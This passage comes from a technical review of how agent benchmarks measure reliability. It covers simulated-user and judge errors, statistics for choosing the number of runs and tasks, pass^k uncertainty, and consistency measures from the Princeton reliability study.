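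Two people then reviewed 120 replies without seeing these verdicts. Both agreed with all 60 "grounded" labels in the sample, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 flags and the other only 30. If about half of all flags are correct, the customer made an error in roughly 3% of replies. The true figure could be several points higher, because a sample of 60 "grounded" labels is too small to rule out missed errors.

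The customer model was the same for every agent, but the flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5, 10.4% with GPT-5.4 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. The human review was too small to confirm these differences. If they are real, the way an agent asks its questions affects how often the customer invents an answer.

Even rare errors of this kind matter for a score as strict as pass^20. The judges flagged 53 replies in GPT-5.4's 1,000 conversations and 9 in Claude Opus 5's. Suppose half of GPT-5.4's flags are correct, each of those errors ruins a run, and the errors are spread evenly over tasks. About 2.5% of runs would then fail because of the customer. An agent that never made a mistake would have a pass@1 of 97.5% but a pass^20 of only 60%. The real effect is probably smaller, because an invented detail doesn't always ruin a run and the errors may cluster in a few tasks. But it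 could still explain part of GPT-5.4's large deficit against Opus 5 on pass^20. An evaluator could check this by recalculating the scores without the flagged runs.

System errors have a similar effect. Thinkingbox counts a crashed run as a failure, and of the 9,157 audited conversations that contained customer replies, 63 (0.7%) ended in a technical error. At that rate, a flawless agent would have a pass^20 of about 87%. For their HumanEval+ tests, Li and colleagues reran attempts interrupted by a connection failure. Rerunning is better when the aim is to measure the agent, provided that the evaluator reports how many runs were repeated and never repeats one because of a wrong answer.

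### ShellBench and the variation of a judge

Final-state grading doesn't work for a task such as writing a note that recommends a restaurant, because many different notes could be good. ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks, uses a language model to grade 90 of them and code tests to grade the other ten. In November, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presented results for 12 models and 53,100 runs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extends them to 19 models and 84,600 runs.

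The makers based the tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each task that the judge grades comes with a folder of emails, receipts, calendar entries and other files, some of which are out of date or contradict each other. The median folder has 188 files. Koc and colleagues ran the models in five scaffolds, with three settings for how much the model reasons and three runs at each setting.

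Averaged over all models and scaffolds, pass@1 was 42.9%, pass@3 was 59.9% and pass^3 was 26.5%. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8% respectively. It therefore both passed and failed in about a quarter of its groups of three runs.

The choice of scaffold affects consistency as well as accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 64.7% in Codex and 55.4% in Claude Code, and its pass^3 was 54.7% and 37.7%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly more accurate in Claude Code than in the scaffold Pi (63.0% against 61.0%) but had a lower pass^3 (44.7% against 48.3%). With 300 groups of runs in each scaffold, a difference that small could be due to chance.

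A ShellBench run passes only if it meets every criterion. In one task, the user asks for a place for dinner and for the exact files that determined the budget and timing. Of 846 runs, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name all the required files. The 26% pass rate greatly understates how often the runs would satisfy someone who only wants a good restaurant, though it might be a fair measure for an auditor who has to trace the decision.

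The criteria also cover unwanted actions, such as revealing private information or recommending a duplicate payment. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 11% broke at least one safety criterion. Not all of these runs did active harm. The most common safety failure on the tasks the makers plan to publish was a plan that didn't properly cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail this criterion just by not mentioning the pickup.

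A judge's errors can make results less consistent. ShellBench's judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which also came third on the benchmark. Koc and colleagues compared its verdicts on 278 individual criteria with human verdicts and found 90% agreement. People agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so a fifth of its fails were wrong. One wrong fail is enough to fail a whole run, so an agent that succeeded three times could be recorded as succeeding only twice.

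As Koc points out, the judge graded each run only once, so some of the variation between runs may come from the judge. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of good runs, an agent that was always right would have a pass^3 of 86%. The simplest way to measure the judge's variation is to save the agent's output and have the judge grade it several times, since any differences between those verdicts come from the judge alone.

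The published ShellBench results also don't distinguish agent failures from infrastructure errors or show which runs the team repeated. The saved records are enough to reproduce the pass@1 figures for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold, but reproducing the other 15 requires a final list of accepted runs.

### CAR-bench and tuning on the test

CAR-bench tests assistants that control functions in a car. A simulated driver makes requests, and the agent has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies. Some tasks are ordinary requests. In others, the benchmark removes a tool or information that the agent needs, and the agent must admit that it can't do what the driver wants. Other requests are ambiguous, and the agent should ask the driver to clarify only if it can't resolve the ambiguity itself. These tasks make CAR-bench useful for checking whether an agent recognises its limits every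 time or only sometimes.

*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran two models three times on each task. GPT-5.5 had a higher pass@1 than GLM-5.2 (75.6% against 71.9%) but a lower pass^3 (59.9% against 62.8%).

Wu and colleagues then tried to make the agents more consistent without retraining them. They collected successful and failed runs, had a language model write instructions based on the differences, and gave the agent the relevant instructions at each turn. GPT-5.5's pass^3 rose to 94.5% on the tasks they had used to write the instructions. On a hidden set of tasks, their system reached only 70% with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though this was a 40% relative improvement over the baseline and won the benchmark's official challenge. Showing that a method improves consistency requires testing it on tasks that its developers didn't use to build it.

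### Which of these tasks are long

Most of these tasks are short. Thinkingbox tasks need an average of 4.4 actions in retail and 8.8 in hotel booking, and the longest needs 19. Agents usually made between 7 and 12 tool calls per run. Some of the tasks fit Wang and colleagues' definition of long-horizon work, because the agent has to keep several systems in agreement and recover from errors. But the tasks don't test whether an agent can keep working toward its goal for hundreds of steps.

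The tasks in τ-bench and CAR-bench are likewise single conversations with a customer or a driver. ShellBench gives agents much more to read, but Koc and colleagues don't report the number of steps per run, and a task with a large folder may still be short if the agent can search the folder. To study long tasks, an evaluator needs a benchmark whose tasks deliberately vary in length, such as the task suite from the research organisation METR, which records how long each task takes a skilled person.

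## Deciding how many runs are enough

An evaluator has to decide how many times to run each task. With too few runs, a second evaluation may give a noticeably different score. Beyond a certain point, extra runs barely make the score more repeatable, and the money is better spent on more tasks.

### How far a single run can mislead

Many papers on programming agents report the share of tasks solved from a single run of each. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much that share changes when the whole benchmark is repeated. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

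Within each combination, the best of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the worst. A developer who compares one run of an old agent with one run of a new one could therefore see a gain of 3 points when nothing has improved. This gap tends to grow as runs are added, so the standard deviation is a better measure. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

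Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the spread. In all six pairs of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the usual setting, though ten runs are too few to show that it rose. Temperature 0 also changed how the agent performed, with DeepSWE's score in one scaffold dropping from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task began to differ within the first few percent of the trajectory. For DeepSWE at its usual temperature of 1.0, the median first difference was at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, it was at token 56. They expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more steps to grow.

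An early difference decided the outcome in the Django example, but early divergence doesn't show how often this happens. At temperature 1.0, two runs will nearly always choose different words within a sentence or so, and most rewordings may lead to the same patch. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet all five runs at a task ended the same way 73% of the time.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

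Milletarì and Kundu split the error in a benchmark score into a part that comes from the agent's runs and a part that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose the benchmark's M tasks are a random sample of some kind of work, and the agent makes N independent runs at each. On a task with success rate p, the result of one run has variance p(1 − p), so the average of N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. The success rate also differs from task to task, with a variance written τ². The observed success rate on a randomly chosen task therefore has a variance of τ² plus the average of p(1 − p)/N. Averaging over M tasks divides this by M:

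variance of the score = (τ² + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Extra runs reduce only the p(1 − p)/N part, while extra tasks reduce the whole variance.

A benchmark of 100 tasks might have a mean success rate of 0.6 and a between-task variance, τ², of 0.10. The average of p² is the squared mean plus the variance, or 0.46, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.6 − 0.46 = 0.14. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points. If the claim is only about these 100 tasks, the τ² term drops out of the formula because the result isn't being generalised to other tasks.

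| Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 0 |

If the claim is about new tasks, going from one run per task to five is worthwhile, but the next 1,500 runs reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points. Running 200 tasks once each would give a standard error of 3.5 points, slightly lower than running 100 tasks five times each, with less than half as many runs. If the claim is about a fixed set of tasks, such as the tests a company repeats after every software update, more runs per task keep reducing the error.

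On SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs of 500 problems, which implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.06 and a between-task variance of about 0.17. By the same calculation, a single-run score has a standard error of about 2.2 points as an estimate of the model's success on new problems of the same kind. Unlimited runs on the same 500 problems would only reduce that to about 1.8.

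The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the work being studied. Milletarì and Kundu point out that benchmark makers often select tasks deliberately, and that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 results as if they were independent gave 2.5. Adding more runs keeps shrinking the pooled standard error, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

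Real leaderboards show the same effect. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reanalysed 52,104 runs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that pooling made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. With proper intervals, 24 of the 25 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking could not be reliably told apart. Neighbours are the hardest to distinguish, though, and most of the 325 possible pairs did differ reliably.

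Even an unlimited number of tasks may not be enough to support a claim about a model apart from its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. They rated the reliability of each ranking from 0 to 1, based on how much of the variation in scores reflects differences that would persist under new conditions. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs had a reliability of at least 0.94, but rankings of the models themselves had only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better in some scaffolds than in others. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. An evaluator who wants to rank models therefore has to test them in several scaffolds.

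### The intraclass correlation

The balance between runs and tasks can be summed up in the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single-run results that lies between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + average of p(1 − p))

In the worked example, the ICC is 0.10/0.24, or 0.42. An ICC of 1 means that the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task, so a second run of the same task adds no information. An ICC of 0 means that all tasks have the same success rate, so repeating an old task is as informative as trying a new one. When estimating the success rate on new tasks, running each sampled task five times instead of once cuts the standard error by 34% if the ICC is 0.3, but only 11% if it is 0.75.

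In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across GAIA's three difficulty levels. They also ran eight models 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. There, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

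They mainly advise using all available questions before adding runs per question. With a budget of 400 runs and a between-question variance five times the within-question variance, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

They also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates took that many runs to settle. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this fall comes from the formula they used. They estimated τ² from the spread of the observed success rates, which includes the run noise p(1 − p)/N, so their estimate of τ² is too large when N is small. If the 64-run figure is about right, this bias alone would produce an ICC estimate of about 0.35 with eight runs.

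An evaluator can subtract the noise instead of making more runs. With c successes in N runs of a task, c(N − c)/(N(N − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), provided N is at least two. Averaging this estimate over tasks and dividing by N gives the amount to subtract from the observed spread. The advice to make 32 runs therefore applies to estimating the ICC without this correction, and estimating accuracy on new questions may take far fewer runs.

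Mustahsan and colleagues also give a standard-error formula that pools all runs. For GPT-5 on GAIA's middle level, it would give an interval of 1.3 points either side of the score. The interval they report in their results is 9.3 points either side. This wider interval is the kind to use because it reflects the differences between questions, which the pooled formula leaves out.

The ICC is a good planning tool but a poor measure of an agent's consistency, which is how Mustahsan and colleagues mainly use it. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, because its success rate doesn't differ between tasks. On GAIA's hardest level, their figures imply that GPT-4o had more consistent outcomes than GPT-5, with two runs of the same question ending differently about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs mostly agreed in failure, since it was right only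 6.6% of the time. But its ICC was 0.30 and GPT-5's was 0.63, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as a large gain in consistency.

### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and average the differences. This cancels much of the variation in difficulty, because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other. The remaining variance comes from how much the true difference between the agents varies across tasks, plus the run noise of both agents.

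A power calculation shows how many tasks and runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a claim about new tasks, the number of tasks required is roughly

M = 7.85 × V / Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the observed task-by-task differences. Suppose the true differences have a variance of 0.04, and each agent has an average p(1 − p) of 0.14. With N runs per agent, V is 0.04 + 0.28/N. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 1,000 tasks with one run each, 300 with five runs each or 170 with twenty. With fewer than about 126 tasks, no number of runs is enough.

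Bjarnason and colleagues did this calculation for a fixed set of tasks. Each agent needs 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores and Δ is the improvement to be detected. At their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to claims about the same 500 problems, not to claims about software problems in general.

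Benchmarks with fewer tasks can detect only large differences. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building and changing video games, ran 13 models 16 times on each of 84 tasks. Even after 17,472 runs, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 9.2 points for the median pair of models.

Comparing more agents raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Ten equally good agents form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would often find a difference by chance. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) tests all pairs jointly and puts agents that the benchmark can't separate in the same tier. In simulations with ten equal agents, this method wrongly split them into different tiers 3–6% of the time.

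To compare pass^k rather than average success, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* labels each task by whether all its runs succeeded, then applies McNemar's test. This test ignores tasks with the same label in both settings and checks whether the others changed mostly in one direction. If eight tasks start succeeding on every run and seven stop doing so, the net gain of one could easily be luck.

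### How uncertain pass^k is

Pass^k needs more runs than pass@1 for the same precision. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of its unbiased estimator, which averages over every group of k runs that can be picked from the N available. Two such groups may share some runs. If they share r of them, both groups contain only successes with probability p^(2k−r), because they include 2k − r different runs. Adding up over all possible overlaps gives

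variance = Σ [C(k, r) × C(N−k, k−r) / C(N, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))

with r running from 1 to k. The fraction in square brackets is the chance that two randomly picked groups share exactly r runs.

The table applies this to 100 fixed tasks that the agent solves 90% of the time, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Score | True value | Standard error with 8 runs | Standard error with 20 runs |
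|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| pass^4 | 66% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| pass^8 | 43% | 5.0 | 2.8 |

With eight runs, the error in pass^8 is nearly five times the error in pass@1, so small differences in pass^8 on a benchmark of this size are weak evidence of a real difference. Claims about new tasks need even wider intervals, because p^k also varies between tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu cite two anonymous 2026 manuscripts that also analyse the uncertainty of pass^k from a limited number of runs: *Are agent reliability rankings real?* and *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*. Both were submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027. Milletarì and Kundu say that neither manuscript covers how this uncertainty combines with the differences between tasks.

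In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator has to put the observed success rate into the variance formula. The result is misleading when every run succeeds. Eight successes in eight runs give a standard error of zero, although an agent with p = 0.9 succeeds in all eight runs 43% of the time.

Bayesian methods avoid the false certainty by combining the results with a prior, a starting distribution for p. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues use this approach in *Don't Pass@k* to put intervals around success rates and decide when two models differ. With a prior that makes every value of p equally likely, eight successes in eight runs give an estimated p of 0.9, a 95% probability that p is above 0.72, and an estimated pass^8 of 0.53 instead of 1.

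That prior is too pessimistic for a benchmark with many tasks that the agent solves nearly every time. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues instead learn the prior from the results on all tasks. They developed the method for pass@k on programming problems, but it should also work for pass^k, because swapping successes and failures turns pass@k into 1 − pass^k.

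*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating models, recommends two to four times k runs as a rule of thumb for estimating pass@k. The worst-case error is the same for pass^k, so pass^4 would need 8 to 16 runs. But the rule depends partly on the benchmark being large. With 974 problems, the worst-case margin of error was at most 2 points, and with 100 it would be about three times as wide.

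### A procedure

1. **Fix the settings and the claim.** Before looking at any results, write down the model version, scaffold, temperature, time limits and grader, and decide how to count crashed runs. State whether the claim is about these tasks or about new ones, since the two need different calculations.

2. **Run a pilot and calculate power.** A few runs on a varied sample of tasks give rough values for τ² and p(1 − p). Don't use a fixed fraction of the benchmark as a shortcut. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that a given fraction may or may not be enough, depending on the decision rule and on which tasks the sample includes.

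3. **Choose the number of runs.** Use every suitable task before adding runs beyond the two needed to measure noise. To report pass^k, make at least 2k runs per task if the budget allows. Then keep to the plan, because someone who stops as soon as the preferred agent is ahead will find too many improvements. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) describes a safe way to stop early, which is to wait until no possible set of remaining results could change the verdict. Suppose a new agent has won none of its first 12 paired comparisons with an old one and lost six, with eight still to come. Even eight straight wins would leave it at 8 to 6, which isn't significant, so the evaluator can stop and keep the old agent.

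4. **Resample by task.** To get a confidence interval for new tasks, draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, and keep all the runs of each task together. Recompute the score, repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method, a task-level bootstrap, works for pass@1 and pass^k alike and already includes the run noise. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, chose it after a pilot gave an ICC of 0.48, which meant that resampling individual runs would have made the intervals too narrow. If groups of tasks share material, resample the groups. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* use only 11 game worlds, but its makers checked and found that this widened the standard errors by just 6% on average.

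5. **Report the number of runs.** *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a good model. It states that each agent made 8 runs at each of 480 tasks, gives pass@1 with a task-level bootstrap interval, and adds pass@8 and pass^8. Publish the number of successes on every task as well, and include all the planned runs. In a robotics test with 50 runs per task variant, *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) found a score of 34.6, but random samples of six runs per variant gave anything from 30.7 to 38.5 in the middle 95% of cases. An evaluator who can choose which six to publish can choose the score.

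## Comparing the actions and costs of different runs

Trajectories from repeated runs show how much an agent's tool choices, step order and costs vary, even when every run ends the same way.

### Turning a run into a list of actions

The usual approach reduces each action to its type, such as the name of a tool or a message to the customer, and ignores the details. Suppose an airline agent handles the same flight change three times:

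| Run | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| A | look up booking, search flights, ask for confirmation, cancel, book |
| B | search flights, look up booking, ask for confirmation, cancel, book |
| C | look up booking, search flights, search flights, cancel, book |

Runs A and B contain the same actions, with the first two swapped. In run C, the agent searches twice and never asks the customer to confirm.

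Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs in two ways. The first is how often each type of action occurs. Let P(a) and Q(a) be the shares of action type a in the two runs, and M(a) the average of those shares. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

The divergence is 0 when the runs have identical shares of each action type and 1 when they have no action type in common. The mix score is 1 minus the divergence. Runs A and B have a mix score of 1. Runs A and C differ in their shares of searches and confirmations, so their divergence is 0.12 and their mix score is 0.88.

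The second comparison covers the order of the actions. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. The order score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer list. Turning A into B takes two replacements out of five actions, so the score is 0.6. Turning A into C takes one, so the score is 0.8.

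If the evaluator averages the mix and order scores, as Rabanser and colleagues do, run C is closer to A (0.84) than B is (0.80). But C broke the airline's rule about confirmation, while the swap in B was harmless. Both measures weight all actions equally, so an auditor has to check required steps separately.

The order score can't be higher than the mix score, because any difference in how often actions occur also takes edits to remove. An agent can therefore have a lower order score without varying its order. To isolate the effect of order, an evaluator can count the edits that would remain if both lists could be freely rearranged, and subtract that count from the edit distance. Order explains both edits between A and B, because neither would remain after rearranging, but not the single edit between A and C, which would still be needed.

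Anyone comparing published scores should also check which formula each one uses. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) defines the Jensen-Shannon distance as the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.12 would become a distance of 0.35.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses simpler measures to estimate how uncertain an agent is. One checks only whether two runs start with the same action. Another divides the number of action types two runs share by the number that appear in either.

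Choosing how finely to label actions takes judgement, and the choice can determine the result. If actions are labelled by tool name, a coding agent that does everything through one command-line tool will have a perfect mix score whatever commands it types. Raj and colleagues found that tool names were too coarse to explain how runs diverged, and concluded that the comparison should include the content of commands. But labelling every distinct command separately would make almost all runs look different. One compromise is to label commands by purpose, such as reading a file, editing it or running tests.

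Raj and colleagues also give more weight to differences late in a run, reasoning that early ones often reflect harmless exploration. In database tasks with reordered column headers, differences between runs occurred on average 22% of the way through for GPT-5-mini and 48% for Kimi-K2. An evaluator should still look at the unweighted score, because an early choice can decide the outcome, as it did in the Django example.

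### Variation in cost and time

For costs, Rabanser and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They calculate it for each resource, such as money, time and number of calls, average the results and convert the average to a score:

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

If five runs of a task cost 10 cents each, the score is 1. If four cost 10 cents and the fifth costs 60, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the coefficient is 1 and the score is 0.37.

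These comparisons include only successful runs, so that differences between successes and failures don't affect the result. This makes sense for studying the agent, but a customer also pays for failed runs. An agent whose costs rise sharply only when it fails would appear to have consistent costs. For budgeting, the evaluator should also report the mean and highest cost across all runs.

### The Princeton study

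Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted GAIA's 165 validation questions and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remained after an audit of the answer keys. Each model ran every task five times, for a total of 955 runs per model. They set the temperature to 0 for models without reasoning and kept the providers' default settings for reasoning models, because users can't change the temperature of those models.

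They also measured predictability, robustness and safety. To test robustness, they reworded the instructions, injected tool errors and changed data formats. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm that could cause. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

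Their main finding is that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has a page for each model. The table compares the τ-bench (airline, clean) page for Claude 3 Haiku with those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Score on 26 τ-bench tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
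|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resource consistency | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 while accuracy nearly quadrupled, partly because Claude 3 Haiku's repeated failures on the same tasks already counted as consistent. With 26 tasks, each consistency score has a standard error of about 0.06, so the 0.03 rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Robustness had little room to improve, since the oldest of the three models already scored 0.98.

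More than four-fifths of the overall gain between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, a score that depends partly on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 if it succeeded 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80% of the time. These numbers are close to the real ones, so better accuracy alone could explain much of the gain. The individual consistency scores are therefore a better guide to steadiness than the overall figure.

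### Which actions, and in what order

Rabanser and colleagues describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar actions in each run but vary the order. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the 15 agents score between 0.71 and 0.90 on the mix of actions and between 0.53 and 0.79 on their order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need more stable planning.

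The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because the formulas guarantee that the order score won't exceed the mix score. Some of the gap would appear even if an agent only added or dropped a step and kept the others in the same order. The gap on GAIA, from 0.07 to 0.23, is large enough that some of it could come from real reordering. Subtracting the edits that the action counts require would show how much.

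Resource consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of roughly 26% to 62% of the mean. Most models' resource use varied more on harder questions. Many Claude models and the Gemini models also took many more actions on these questions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but they don't test this. Some of the pattern arises because an agent that fails consistently also has high outcome consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (13%) has the same outcome consistency as the most accurate (79%), 0.84. Its order score is only 0.55, so it mostly fails by different routes. Consistent failure can't explain every case, because an agent with 26% accuracy has an order score of 0.76, well above the most accurate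 agent's 0.61.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but they improved less in reliability than in accuracy, and on τ-bench their consistency was not significantly better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the other models ran at temperature 0, while the reasoning models kept their usual randomness. The two groups also contain models of different ages and sizes, and only GPT-5.2 appears both with and without reasoning.

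### Rewording, faults and changed formats

For each robustness test, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. The ratio compares totals, so an agent that fails ten tasks it normally passes and passes ten it normally fails gets a perfect score. Because of the cap, chance can lower a perfectly robust agent's score but can't raise it.

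The rewording test used GPT-4o to write five versions of every instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, a wider spread than for changed formats (0.91 to 1.00). Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because few sequences of tool calls are valid there, while on GAIA it can lead an agent to run a different web search.

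Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. One original question in the published examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. Anyone repeating this test should have a person check that each version sets the same task.

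In the fault test, the software selected 20% of calls for an error, such as a timeout, a server failure or a rate limit. Fourteen of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 on GAIA, and the other scored 0.62. But the test seems to have been mild, because in the published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then return an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls would see an error in about one run in five.

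The format test renamed data fields, changed dates and times to other styles and wrapped tool responses in an extra layer. High scores on this test show only that agents can handle these particular changes. When Raj and colleagues switched function-calling tasks from JSON to XML, another common data format, the accuracy of Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold fell to 0.1%. The model made the right calls in JSON but wrote XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags.

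Their work also suggests a way to extend the comparison from accuracy to actions. Two runs of the same instruction already differ, so comparing one original run with one reworded run will overstate the effect of the wording. Raj and colleagues' test runs each version several times and checks whether runs of different versions differ more than runs of the same version.

### Confidence, safety and the limits of the study

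After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence is closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in older ones. On GAIA, however, recent models are no better at telling which of their own answers are wrong. They have improved somewhat on τ-bench, but for most models, keeping only the highest-confidence runs worked no better than picking runs at random.

The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

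Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used two benchmarks and only one scaffold for each. The language model that judged safety may be unreliable. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weights. Setting the temperature to 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

Princeton's public tracker still covers the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study's conclusions have not been tested on models released after May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

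A perfectly accurate classifier is automatically fair, but that doesn't help anyone judge an imperfect one. Rabanser and colleagues use this analogy to answer the objection that capable agents will be reliable anyway. In their plain-language account, they estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work unattended would have to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before its reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

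They also admit that the trend could prove them wrong, since agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if it continued in a straight line. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a guess about future engineering, and results from 15 models can't show whether it is right.

### Does taking the same actions predict success?

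The Princeton measures describe an agent's path but don't show whether a consistent path leads to better results. Yagubyan tested this on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. He gave six models ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, and ran each model ten times on every task at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 trajectories.

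He compared the order of tools using the normalized edit distance, then compared the arguments, or details passed to each tool. The argument score at each step is the number of matching details divided by the number of distinct details in the two runs. If two runs schedule a meeting for the same date and time but give it different titles, two of the four distinct details match, so the score is 0.5.

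Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The overall gap between tool similarity (0.87) and argument similarity (0.69) arises partly because Yagubyan matches calls by position. One extra call early in a run misaligns all the later ones and lowers their argument scores.

Yagubyan then grouped the results by how similar the tool sequences were. The agents succeeded 90.2% of the time where similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Tool similarity correlated with success (0.32). The correlation for argument similarity was 0.12, which was not statistically significant, and he concluded that variation in arguments is harmless.

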